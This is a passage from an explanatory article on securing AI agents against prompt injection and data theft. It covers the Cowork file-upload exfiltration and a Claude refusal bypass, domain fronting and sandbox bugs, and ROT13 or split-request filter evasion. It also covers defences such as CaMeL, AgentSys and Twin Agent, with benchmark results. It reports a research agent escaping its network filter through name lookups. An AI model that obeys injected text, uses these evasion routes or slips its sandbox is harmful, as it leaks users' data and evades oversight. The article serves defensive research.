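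5. The proxy saw that the request was going to Anthropic, which Cowork must contact in order to work, and let it through.
6. The file arrived in the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

The file was a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration, but in a separate test the more resistant Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records in the same way.

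The attacker got the data out without escaping from the virtual machine. Anthropic's engineers wrote that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Keeping the user's credentials outside the virtual machine did not prevent this, because the attacker supplied a key.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same route in claude.ai in October 2025. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a hostile document makes Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it. Claude often refused when the document contained a visible access key, but complied once he surrounded the request with harmless code. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, and said five days later that this had been a mistake.

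### An allowed domain is a set of functions

After the Cowork report, Anthropic's engineers stopped thinking of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and started thinking of it as a grant of capabilities, because allowing a domain also allows every function the agent can reach there. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's servers to run the model, but that access also let it upload files to anyone's Anthropic account.

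A new proxy closes this route by tying requests to the session. It reads the requests that each Cowork virtual machine sends to Anthropic and passes only those that carry the machine's own token. It rejects the attacker's key, so the upload fails. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere. Rehberger had similarly suggested that the sandbox should communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

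The engineers put this proxy inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell whether a request came from Cowork or another program. An attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to tamper with the proxy. The fix also covers only one service. Rehberger had warned that other domains on claude.ai's default list, including software download sites, might allow similar thefts.

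### The phishing exercise

Claude stole cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of Anthropic's phishing exercise in February 2026. The injection came directly through the user, whereas the Cowork attack hid its instructions in a file. The engineers say a human contractor would have followed the same script.

An allowlist would have stopped this attack as written, but perhaps not a version that used the attacker's account on an allowed service. The prompt also told Claude to encode the credentials before sending them, which could hide them from a filter that searches outgoing traffic for keys and passwords.

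### Four ways to limit connections

Developers can limit what an agent sends in several ways, and they often combine them.

| Arrangement | What it stops | What it misses | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | all direct network traffic from the compartment | tools that run outside the compartment | anything online, including calls to a provider's model |
| Domain allowlist | traffic to unlisted domains | uploads to an attacker's account on an allowed service | open-ended browsing |
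| Proxy that inspects requests | requests with the wrong account or target | disguised data in a request that looks normal | use of programs that reject the proxy's certificate |
| Credentials added outside | theft of the key or password | misuse of the access it gives, and theft of documents | some requests that the proxy cannot sign |

A container without a network cannot even look up a domain name. Anthropic's deployment guide pairs this setup with a single channel to a proxy on the host. Without even that channel, the agent would need a model on the owner's computer and files the owner had already supplied. It could sort old invoices this way, but not do any of the three errands. Even then, a steered agent could put private data into a document that the owner later sends to someone.

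A domain allowlist does not depend on the model recognising an attack. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested agents by giving them a fake secret token and a web page to summarise, and the page told the agent to send the token to the attacker's server. Ten kinds of plainly worded attack all failed against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When the page presented the token as a routine part of the request, such as a checksum, two versions succeeded in all 20 trials. The reworded attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time when the model had no instruction to keep the token confidential and 31.9% when it had one, a difference that could be due to chance.

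An allowlist containing only the trusted server blocked every attack, because each attack had to reach a server that was not on the list. The attacker had no account on the trusted server, so the test did not cover the method used against Cowork.

In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues also found that network controls (allowlists and checks on redirects from one site to another) worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. They hid instructions in a web page's title and description, which some assistants load automatically to preview a link. The attack made a small Qwen model send out private data in about 89% of runs, and checks on the agent's answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The set-up made theft easy, since the private data was plainly visible to the agent and its standing instructions covered only how to use the tools.

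Real allowlists tend to include services that anyone can join. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which research and development agents may contact Anthropic, GitHub and the project-planning service Linear, while operations agents may contact Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. These lists prevent an agent from sending records to an arbitrary mail server. But an attacker can open an account on GitHub, Slack or Telegram, so a theft like the one from Cowork is still possible unless another control checks whose account a request uses.

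The lists of permitted connections also need upkeep. Large services change their network addresses, which is a problem for Qubes users too, and programmers need temporary exceptions while they build something new.

Claude Code's sandbox filters by domain name, so its rules still work when a site's IP address changes. The list of allowed domains starts empty, and by default the user decides whether to allow each new domain that a command needs. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data out. The sandbox's proxy relies on the domain name that the program gives and, by default, does not decrypt the traffic. A program may therefore be able to name an allowed domain and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection, a technique called domain fronting. Most database drivers and some other programs ignore the proxy, so they cannot connect even to allowed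 domains.

The filter itself can have bugs. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* covers two, both since fixed. One caused a setting that should have blocked all outgoing traffic to allow connections anywhere. The other let a specially formed domain name pass as approved but lead to the attacker's server. That bug lasted from the sandbox's general release in October 2025 until the end of March 2026.

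**Proxies that inspect requests.** A proxy that decrypts traffic can check what the agent is trying to do at an allowed domain. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Git, the system programmers use to track and share code. Before adding the login token and forwarding the agent's changes to GitHub, the proxy checks that they are going to the configured branch, one line of work within a project. An agent steered by prompt injection can still put bad code in that branch, but it cannot use the proxy to change another one.

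Searching requests for stolen data is much less reliable than a rule about accounts or branches, which the proxy can enforce without recognising the data. Rahman and Kim tried a filter that undid common encodings before looking for the secret token, but it missed every attack that used ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Lan and colleagues split the data across several requests, which reduced the leakage visible in a single request by 73% and got past simple filters.

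The proxy needs its own certificate to decrypt traffic, and the developer must install that certificate in the compartment so that programs accept it. Some programs accept only a particular certificate from the service they contact, so they stop working.

**Adding credentials outside the compartment** protects the key itself. *Caging the Agents* reports an audit that found 12 access keys in a startup file, and a redesign that moved them to a separate container. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports tests of Corvic Security Vault, a commercial product that takes this approach. The agent named a service, and the vault made the authenticated request. The agent never held a reusable credential, and unrelated sites received none. The tests used the researchers' own accounts and were limited to reading data. According to the paper, the remaining risk lies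 mainly in what the agent may do with its access and who approves it.

Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real key, and its proxy swaps in the real key when a request leaves. The user can list the domains that should receive each key. Without that list, the proxy swaps in the key for every allowed domain, so an agent steered by an injected prompt could send the key to any of them. Some requests to Amazon's cloud services fail because the proxy cannot recompute their signatures after the swap.

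### Tracekit Box

Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source system, released in October, that uses all four ideas. Each job runs in its own Firecracker microVM without a network card. The agent can communicate only through a few channels to the host computer, which Ghosh calls doors. If the agent wants to download a software package, for example, the request takes this path:

1. A program in the microVM sends the request to a proxy on the host.
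2. If the domain is on the allowlist, the host looks up its address. It refuses private addresses, such as those of other computers on the office network.
3. A separate program called a signer, which the agent cannot reach, allows or refuses the connection and adds its decision to a signed record.
4. If the domain is not on the allowlist, a person at the host has two minutes to approve it.
5. The proxy checks that the encrypted connection names the same domain as the request, then lets the traffic through.

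The microVM contains only placeholders for keys. The proxy inserts a real key only in one specified header of requests to domains the user has chosen for that key. When the job ends, the agent's changes to the project come back as a list of edits, and the signer must approve every file before the system writes any of them. If the signer stops responding, the agent cannot start new connections.

Ghosh ran 13 checks on the complete system, including attempts to reach an unlisted site and to send a key in the wrong header. All 13 passed in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download the software and start the microVM. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records covering 7 commands and 39 connections.

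Ghosh also tested the code with fuzzing, which feeds a program many odd inputs to make it fail. The 15 fuzzing tests found nine flaws, all now fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the log listed the right one, so the log would not have revealed the leak.

The 13 checks were scripted, and nobody has yet reported putting a capable agent in the system and telling it to escape. Ghosh also did not measure how much the system slows an agent down.

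Tracekit Box controls which services an agent contacts but not what it sends them. Ghosh describes no rule that would block the Cowork upload. The attacker's key is neither a placeholder nor one of the user's real keys, so it should not cause the proxy to block the upload. The signed record might help the user discover the theft afterwards. Some allowed services also fetch material from other sites on request. Ghosh gives the example of a download service for the Go programming language, which an agent could use to send project data to a domain the attacker chooses.

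### Name lookups and search queries

Data can leak before an agent connects to a website. To find the site's address, a computer sends the site's name to other computers on the internet, and that name can carry information. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which its network filter did not cover. No attacker had told the agent to do this. In Tracekit Box, the microVM cannot make lookups, and the host does not look up an unlisted name until the signer and a person have approved the connection.

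Search queries can also reveal private information, because the search company receives their text even if the agent never opens a result. Allowing the agent to contact only the search engine does not prevent this.

### Network rules for the three errands

The office owner could set different rules for each agent. The research agent has to open pages from anywhere, so a short allowlist would make it nearly useless, but it could leak only research notes. The shopping agent needs to connect only to the shop and its payment service. Hidden text could still make it post the owner's address in a public review, unless its tools or a proxy allow only searches and orders.

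Even if a rule lets the mail agent connect only to the mail server, the agent can still email data to anyone through that server. The owner would also need a control that reads the agent's requests and checks the recipient. This control could allow replies to the supplier and block a message to a stranger.

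## Passing results from an isolated reader to an agent that can act

Separate agents still need to share some information. For example, a shopping agent may need to know which ink cartridge the supplier's email recommends. If the agent holds the payment card and reads the email itself, it is exposed to any instructions hidden in it. An isolated reader, a model instance without powerful tools, could instead read the email and pass back a limited result. How much this protects the owner depends on what the result can contain and what the shopping agent does with it.

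### Turning a PDF into pictures

Qubes users have a similar problem with documents. Opening a malicious PDF in a disposable qube contains the attack, but the user may want the document back in the work qube, and a compromised disposable could return another malicious PDF.

Qubes has a converter that restricts what the disposable can send back.

1. The user right-clicks the PDF in the work qube and chooses "Convert in disposable qube".
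2. A new disposable opens the file and draws each page as a grid of coloured dots.
3. The disposable sends back the width and height of each page and the colour of every dot.
4. The work qube checks that the amount of data fits the dimensions, and treats all of it as colours.
5. The work qube builds a new PDF from the pictures, saves it under the original name, and moves the original to a separate folder.

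An attacker who controls the disposable can send any data, but the work qube will only turn it into a picture. At worst, the page will look like static. This works only if the receiving program doesn't infer the format from the data. Many image programs would open an incoming PDF as a PDF, so the converter's developer had to configure the program to read the data only as raw colours.

The new file is larger than the original, and Qubes OS warns that users cannot search its text without character recognition software.

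Converting a page to an image removes hostile code but leaves any visible text. White text on a white background disappears, but pale grey or black text survives, and a model that can read images can read it as easily as before. The pixels are safe for an image program, which treats them only as colours, but a language model can mistake almost any text in the image for a command.

### Two models and a controller

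Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, sits between them. If the office owner asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and call it `$VAR1`.
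2. The controller stores the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the owner.
6. The controller puts the summary on the screen.

The privileged model sees only the names of the variables. Hidden text in the email can change the summary, but it cannot make the privileged model call a tool. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and show it to the privileged model.

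Variables work well when the assistant only has to move text from one place to another. They are less useful when the next step depends on what the email says, because the privileged model cannot read it.

The privileged model also cannot tell if a variable contains something harmful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a quarantined model that drafts a reply to an email. An attacker could make it hide private data in the draft using invisible characters, or include an injection aimed at the recipient's assistant. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, also checks where each piece of data may go. Willison credits it with fixing a flaw in his design.

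An attacker could also fool the owner with a summary that asks them to copy a block of encoded text into a website, which would give the attacker everything the quarantined model had read. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants less pleasant to use and harder to build, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would remove the protection.

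### A fresh reader for each document

If one quarantined model reads a dozen product reviews together, hidden text in one review can change what the model reports about the others. The map-reduce pattern prevents this by giving each document its own reader. This is the "map" step, and the "reduce" step then combines the readers' results. The pattern is named after a method for processing large amounts of data on many computers.

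Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. Without isolation, instructions in one malicious file could get the agent to collect other files and send them to an attacker. In the map-reduce version, a fresh reader checks each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. The agent then sends the files that got a "yes". A malicious file can still trick its reader into giving the wrong answer, but an attacker could get the same result by putting a real invoice in the file.

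The reduce step can be ordinary code, such as a program that counts the answers. It can also be a model with tools, as long as code first checks that each answer has a safe form, such as a number.

The office owner could use this pattern to choose a printer. A separate reader would check each review against a list of points, such as "good price" and "easy to use", and a program would add up the results. A hostile review could claim every point for its own printer, as an ordinary fake review could, but it could not affect how other readers assess reviews of a rival printer. Someone has to write the list beforehand, though, so complaints about anything left off it, such as noise, would be lost.

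The same trade-off appears in programming. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of no more than 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive this conversion, but the explanations and examples that programmers rely on are also lost. The researchers accept such losses because they doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

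### IsolateGPT and the attacks on it

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build a full system of isolated models, designed for assistants that use apps from many developers. A central hub plans the work, and each app runs in a "spoke" with its own model and memory. Spokes can send each other messages only through the hub, where ordinary code checks that each message has the right format. Code can check a date or a whole number, but the user has to approve free text.

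In one test, a malicious ride-hailing app contained an instruction for the model to add $10 to a competitor's fares. The attack worked when both apps shared a context. In IsolateGPT, the instruction stayed in the malicious app's spoke, and the competitor's fare remained correct.

The researchers also ran 1,598 attacks using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as asking the user for permission, and the system displayed a warning every time. The test did not measure how many users would have granted permission despite the warning. The researchers excluded attacks within a single app, so the design was not meant to stop a hostile email from misusing the mail app.

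*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) later reported three attacks on IsolateGPT. In two, a malicious app's output disrupted a task or hijacked the part of the hub that manages execution. In the third, the app's description manipulated the hub's planning. The hub needs these descriptions to choose between apps, and IsolateGPT treated them as trustworthy.

ACE, the researchers' alternative, first writes an abstract plan using only the user's request. It then chooses an app for each step, checks the finished plan against rules about where information may go, and runs it. ACE blocked the three new attacks and every attack in InjecAgent, a standard set of injection tests. But because ACE fixes the plan before running any app, it cannot easily respond to unexpected content in an email.

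The evidence about IsolateGPT's usefulness is also conflicting. Wu and colleagues found that it handled test requests as well as a version without isolation did, and took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of them. In a later test on AgentDojo, using the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it completed only about 6% of tasks.

### AgentSys

That later test comes from Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, published in February. Their system lets the main agent change its plans as it learns more, but keeps raw tool results out of its context. If the main agent wants to know which cartridge the supplier recommends, the following happens:

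1. The main agent asks for the email and specifies what it wants back, such as a text field called "cartridge". It has to do this before it sees any result.
2. The mail tool fetches the email, and the system starts a new worker to read it.
3. The worker receives the email, the requested format and a short list of earlier tool calls. It doesn't receive the owner's request or the main agent's history.
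4. If the worker needs another tool, such as one that opens an attachment, the result goes to another new worker.
5. Before a worker can do anything with side effects, such as sending a message, a separate model called the validator has to approve it. The validator sees the owner's request and the list of tool calls, but no raw results.
6. If the validator refuses, another model deletes anything that looks like an instruction from the email, and the worker starts again. The system limits the number of retries.
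7. The worker returns its answer, and the main agent continues without ever seeing the email.

The final check only requires the answer to be a valid JSON object (JSON is a common format for structured data), so the main agent accepts answers that don't match the requested fields. A text field can also contain an instruction. The validator has a similar weakness, because it reads the details of the proposed action, which come from a worker that may already be following the attacker's instructions.

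AgentSys nevertheless did well on AgentDojo. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini, including two versions of AgentSys with parts removed.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Tool filter | 61.5% | 50.7% | 8.3% |
| Progent | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 47.9% | 1.3% |
| IsolateGPT | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
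| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentSys with isolated workers only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% |
| AgentSys without isolated workers | 62.5% | 50.2% | 8.6% |

Isolated workers alone stopped most attacks. Adding the validator and deleting instructions stopped some of the rest and helped the agent complete more tasks. IsolateGPT's perfect score means little, because an agent that fails at nearly everything will usually fail at the attacker's task too. On ASB, a second benchmark, 4.25% of attacks succeeded against AgentSys.

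Wen and colleagues think isolation helps partly because hostile text normally stays in the context, where it can influence the agent at every later step. Without a defense, attacks on tasks that required four tool calls succeeded 60.5% of the time when the text arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and never with the fourth. With AgentSys, no attack succeeded on tasks that required four or more calls.

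The researchers also wrote an attack aimed at the return channel. It contained an instruction for the worker to add a field with the attacker's message whenever it had to produce a set of data fields. This raised the overall attack success rate to 1.4%, and an automated method that revised the attack after each failure raised it to 2.1%. Banking tasks were the most vulnerable, at 6.9%. The main results held across six models, but the researchers ran these stronger attacks only on GPT-4o-mini.

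AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, mostly because it calls many extra models. It may also perform poorly on open-ended research, where the main agent can't specify in advance what information it needs.

### Twin Agent

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, published in July, try to solve this problem by letting the reader decide what the other agent needs to know. The Explore Agent sees everything, including untrusted text, but cannot act. The Safe Agent can act but never sees the untrusted text. At each step:

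1. The Explore Agent reads the Safe Agent's history so far and works out what it would do next in the same position.
2. If the Safe Agent lacks a fact it needs for that step, the Explore Agent writes a short hint. Otherwise it sends nothing.
3. The system cuts off or blocks hints that exceed a limit, which was 100 or 200 characters depending on the test.
4. A detector checks the hint and blocks it if it looks like an injection.
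5. The Safe Agent reads the hint and acts.

The idea comes from video compression, which stores only the differences between consecutive frames. The two agents already share most of the context, so a hint only has to supply what is missing.

The design depends on the assumption that it is hard to write a short injection that both gets past the detector and works on the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues base this assumption on their observation that successful attacks on the strongest current models tend to be long, because the attacker has to persuade the model gradually.

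The researchers tested this on three benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix bugs in real software projects, and the researchers added instructions to the bug reports telling the agent to delete a file or write a secret code into one. DecodingTrust-Agent covers office software, and they used 60 of its customer management and finance tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary agent: tasks completed | Ordinary agent: successful attacks | Twin Agent: tasks completed | Twin Agent: successful attacks |
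|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 97.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 41.5% | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 10.0% | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 26.7% | 93.3% | 3.3% |

When the researchers blocked all communication between the two agents on SWE-bench, no attack succeeded, but the agent fixed no bugs because it could not see the bug reports. Passing it hints of even a few words at a time helped enormously. Hints worked less well in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the share completed fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

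Hu and colleagues then tried a stronger attack on SWE-bench. They automatically generated 20 hints that might mislead the Safe Agent, and put instructions in the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy one of them word for word. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent did so every time. In the full test, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all tasks.

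One successful hint was only 88 characters long. It stated that a program was failing because a certain string was missing from the end of a file. Like many poisoned memories, it contained no order. The string was the attacker's secret code, and it was in fact missing, so a check of the file would have seemed to confirm the hint.

The researchers repeated the 11 tasks five times each, and none of the 55 attempts succeeded. They conclude that the original failures were due to chance. But if each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no successes in 55 attempts, so the result is weak evidence that the attack is less dangerous than it first appeared.

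With hints of up to 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run on SWE-bench as the ordinary agent. The researchers offer no formal guarantee, and they did not optimise attacks spread over several hints because that would have been too expensive.

### How much a return value can carry

These designs all restrict what comes back from the reader, and the restriction can be measured. If a return value can take *M* different forms, it carries at most log₂ *M* bits. A text of *L* characters, each chosen from an alphabet of *A* symbols, has *A*^*L* possible forms and therefore carries at most

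*L* × log₂ *A* bits.

The basic ASCII character set has 128 symbols, so each character carries up to 7 bits.

| Return value | Possible values | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four cartridges | 4 | 2 bits |
| A delivery date within a year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| A price below $10,000, to the cent | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| A hint of 100 characters | 128^100 | 700 bits |
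| A text of 200 characters | 128^200 | 1,400 bits |

If the isolated reader can pass the shopping agent only a choice among the four cartridges that fit the printer, an attacker can use the supplier's email to make the agent order the wrong one, but not to make it do anything else. If the reader can pass 200 characters of free text, the attacker has room for a web address, an instruction and a false reason to follow it.

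The limit applies to each message, so the total grows with the number of messages. If an Explore Agent sends 30 hints of 100 characters, they can carry up to 21,000 bits. The Safe Agent keeps earlier hints in its history, so an attacker could deliver a longer argument in pieces. Map-reduce is less exposed. A dozen readers that each answer "yes" or "no" return 12 bits in total, but each document controls only one of those bits.

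A 200-character field can carry more than 1,400 bits if it permits emoji, other alphabets or invisible characters. AgentSys specifies which fields contain text, but Wen and colleagues don't describe a maximum length for them.

Reducing the capacity of the return value also limits data theft. If a reader has access to private data, a hostile document can make it put that data in the return value, and the receiving agent might then send it somewhere. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key two bits at a time would take at least 128 replies.

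A channel's safety depends on what the receiver does with the data as well as on the channel's capacity. A page from the Qubes PDF converter, at 150 dots per inch, contains about 52 million bits, and the work qube can accept them safely because it only displays them. A language model that can spend money may be at risk from far fewer bits.

### When one bit is enough

Suppose the office owner adds a fourth errand and has an assistant pay the supplier's invoices. An isolated reader examines each invoice and returns one bit, "approved" or "not approved". A thief who controls the supplier's email account sends a forged invoice containing hidden instructions to approve it. The reader returns "approved", and the payment agent sends the money.

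The loss happened because the owner made payment depend on the reader's answer. No instruction from the attacker reached the payment agent, and the isolation between compartments did not fail. In the example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the reader also returned one bit about an invoice, but a wrong answer only sent an extra file to the accounts department, where someone might notice it.

A test that checks only for unauthorised tool calls could miss this attack, because the owner authorised the payment agent to pay approved invoices. A tool filter would not help for the same reason.

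A safer reader would return facts that a program can check, such as the order number and the amount. Ordinary code could compare them with the owner's list of unpaid orders. If they match, the code would send the payment to the account number already on file, even if the invoice lists a different one. The thief could no longer get paid just by getting the reader to return "yes". This is less convenient for the owner, since someone has to keep the list up to date and deal with any invoice that doesn't match.

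Some decisions have no record to check against. If the research agent's reader wrongly reports that the office may throw its old monitors in the ordinary rubbish, that one false bit could lead to a fine. The owner would have to check the rule on an official website.

### Trusting a summary more than its source

People and programs can easily treat a reader's output as trusted, even though it is as untrustworthy as the text it came from. The first version of the Qubes PDF converter added `.trusted.pdf` to its output filenames. The label meant that the file was safe to open, but someone in a hurry might think it meant that an invoice inside was genuine.

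A model's summary makes this mistake more tempting. The owner might notice that an email comes from an odd address or contains a strange paragraph about AI assistants, but a summary leaves these clues out and presents the attacker's claim in the assistant's usual clear style. Another agent may also give the summary more weight because it came from part of the same system. In 2023, when developers were starting to chain models together, Willison advised them to treat everything a quarantined model produces as "potentially radioactive", even after it has passed through further models.

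A second reader adds little protection if it is the same model reading the same document. Whatever fooled the first will probably fool the second, and their agreement will make a false claim look better supported.

Labelling the reader's output as untrusted helps. In Twin Agent, the Safe Agent's standing instructions say that hints are untrusted background information and must never be treated as commands. Hu and colleagues found that these instructions and the detector each made attacks less successful, and worked best together. But the label is only more text for the model to interpret, and it did not prevent the 11 successful attacks.

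The reader could also return an exact quotation, and ordinary code could check that it appears in the original document. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest something similar for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The chatbot finds the relevant parts of the official leaflet and shows them to the patient unchanged. This stops the model from inventing a reassuring sentence, but an attacker might still get it to leave out a warning. For the recycling research, a quotation would prove only that the sentence was in the article, which anyone could have written.

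## Rules that track where data came from

Qubes applies its window colours and qrexec rules to whole compartments. If the owner copies a file from the untrusted qube to the work qube and moves it out of the folder for incoming files, nothing distinguishes it from the office's own documents.

To answer the supplier, an assistant has to combine the supplier's email with the office's order list, so it cannot keep the two in separate compartments. Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, labels the data instead. Software copies the labels whenever the data moves and checks them before each action.

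### Two labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The origin label marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. The secrecy label lists the people who may read it. If an agent combines data *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are trusted, and its permitted readers are

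readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

the people who may read both.

| Data | Origin | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | untrusted | owner, supplier |
| Office's order list | trusted | owner, bookkeeper |
| Reply that draws on both | untrusted | owner |

Two rules then decide which tool calls the agent may make. It may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the call. It may send data only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. Under the second rule alone, hidden text could still steer the agent, but the agent could send the correspondence only to people already allowed to read it.

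Both rules block the reply in the table, even though the owner asked for it. Someone has to write exceptions, such as one that lets the supplier read the lines of the list about its own orders.

Labels also spread quickly through a language model. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced an output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. After an ordinary agent reads one stranger's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted. When Costa and colleagues enforced such rules on an ordinary GPT-4o agent, the share of tasks it completed in AgentDojo fell from 75% to 37% for office tasks and from 93.3% to 20% for Slack tasks.

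### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, avoids much of this problem by planning the whole task before reading anything untrusted. It builds on Willison's split between a privileged model and a quarantined one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how the privileged model writes its plan as a program in the Python language. If the owner asks the assistant to accept the supplier's delivery date if it is Thursday and otherwise to request Thursday, the program might look like this:

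```
email = latest_email(sender="supplier")
day = ask_reader("Which delivery day?", email)
if day == "Thursday":
    send_email(to="supplier", body="Thursday is fine.")
else:
    send_email(to="supplier", body="Could you come on Thursday?")
```

1. The privileged model writes the program from the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools. It never sees the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email and records where it came from.
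3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a day. The interpreter records that the day depends on the email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against the security rules.

Hidden text in the email can change the day, and therefore which reply the supplier gets, but it cannot make the assistant forward last month's correspondence, because the program has no line that does that. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the attacker's remaining influence "branch steering".

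The rules in step 4 cover the case where an attacker gets the quarantined model to put private data into a message. A secrecy rule can block the message if the recipient isn't allowed to read that data.

### How much CaMeL can still do

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports 2025 results in which CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

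AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan nearly all of the benchmark's tasks in advance. *DRIFT* (2025) tested CaMeL on the six tasks that require a change of plan, and CaMeL completed none of them. In February 2026, *AgentDyn* reported that CaMeL also completed none of 60 open-ended tasks with any of four models, while GPT-4o without a defense completed 53%. CaMeL's attack success rate of zero therefore means little, as with IsolateGPT.

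Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. They divided each task among several agents, one coordinating the others, and ran CaMeL on every agent without any security rules. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which seem to write better plans.

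Most of the failures still came from planning too early. In some cases, an agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period. The program had already been written, so it kept running with the wrong data.

### When one agent instructs another

The same researchers found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes data to another. In their demonstration, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' data, which contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and wrote a program that also sent the data to an outsider.

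Every agent followed CaMeL's design, but the label marking text as untrusted disappeared when the text passed from one agent to the next. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends requests and data separately. The receiving agent's privileged model receives only the request, and the interpreter rejects any request that contains tool results.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on a version of AgentDojo that the researchers divided among several agents. Each figure is based on 949 test cases.

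| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL on individual agents used this weakness. The attacks were too weak to show whether GPT-5.5 needs CaMeL. The office owner would be at risk if the mail agent pasted the supplier's words into a request to the shopping agent.

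Multi-CaMeL also inherits a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a discount. If the email does not mention one, the variable may keep its trusted label even though its value depends on the email.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan one step at a time. It labels every message and tool result, and hides a result from the planning model only if showing it would make the context less trusted. It stores the hidden text in a variable, as in Willison's design.

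Suppose the owner asks the assistant to check the supplier's latest email and, if it proposes a delivery, add it to the calendar.

1. The planning model calls the mail tool. It sees any fields that the system trusts, such as the time the email arrived, but FIDES replaces the subject and body with variables.
2. The planning model asks an isolated model whether the email proposes a delivery. The answer has to be "yes" or "no".
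3. The planning model looks at the answer. The answer is untrusted, but its label also records that it is only a yes or no, and a rule can accept so small an influence.
4. The planning model asks the isolated model for the date and time, which stay hidden in another variable.
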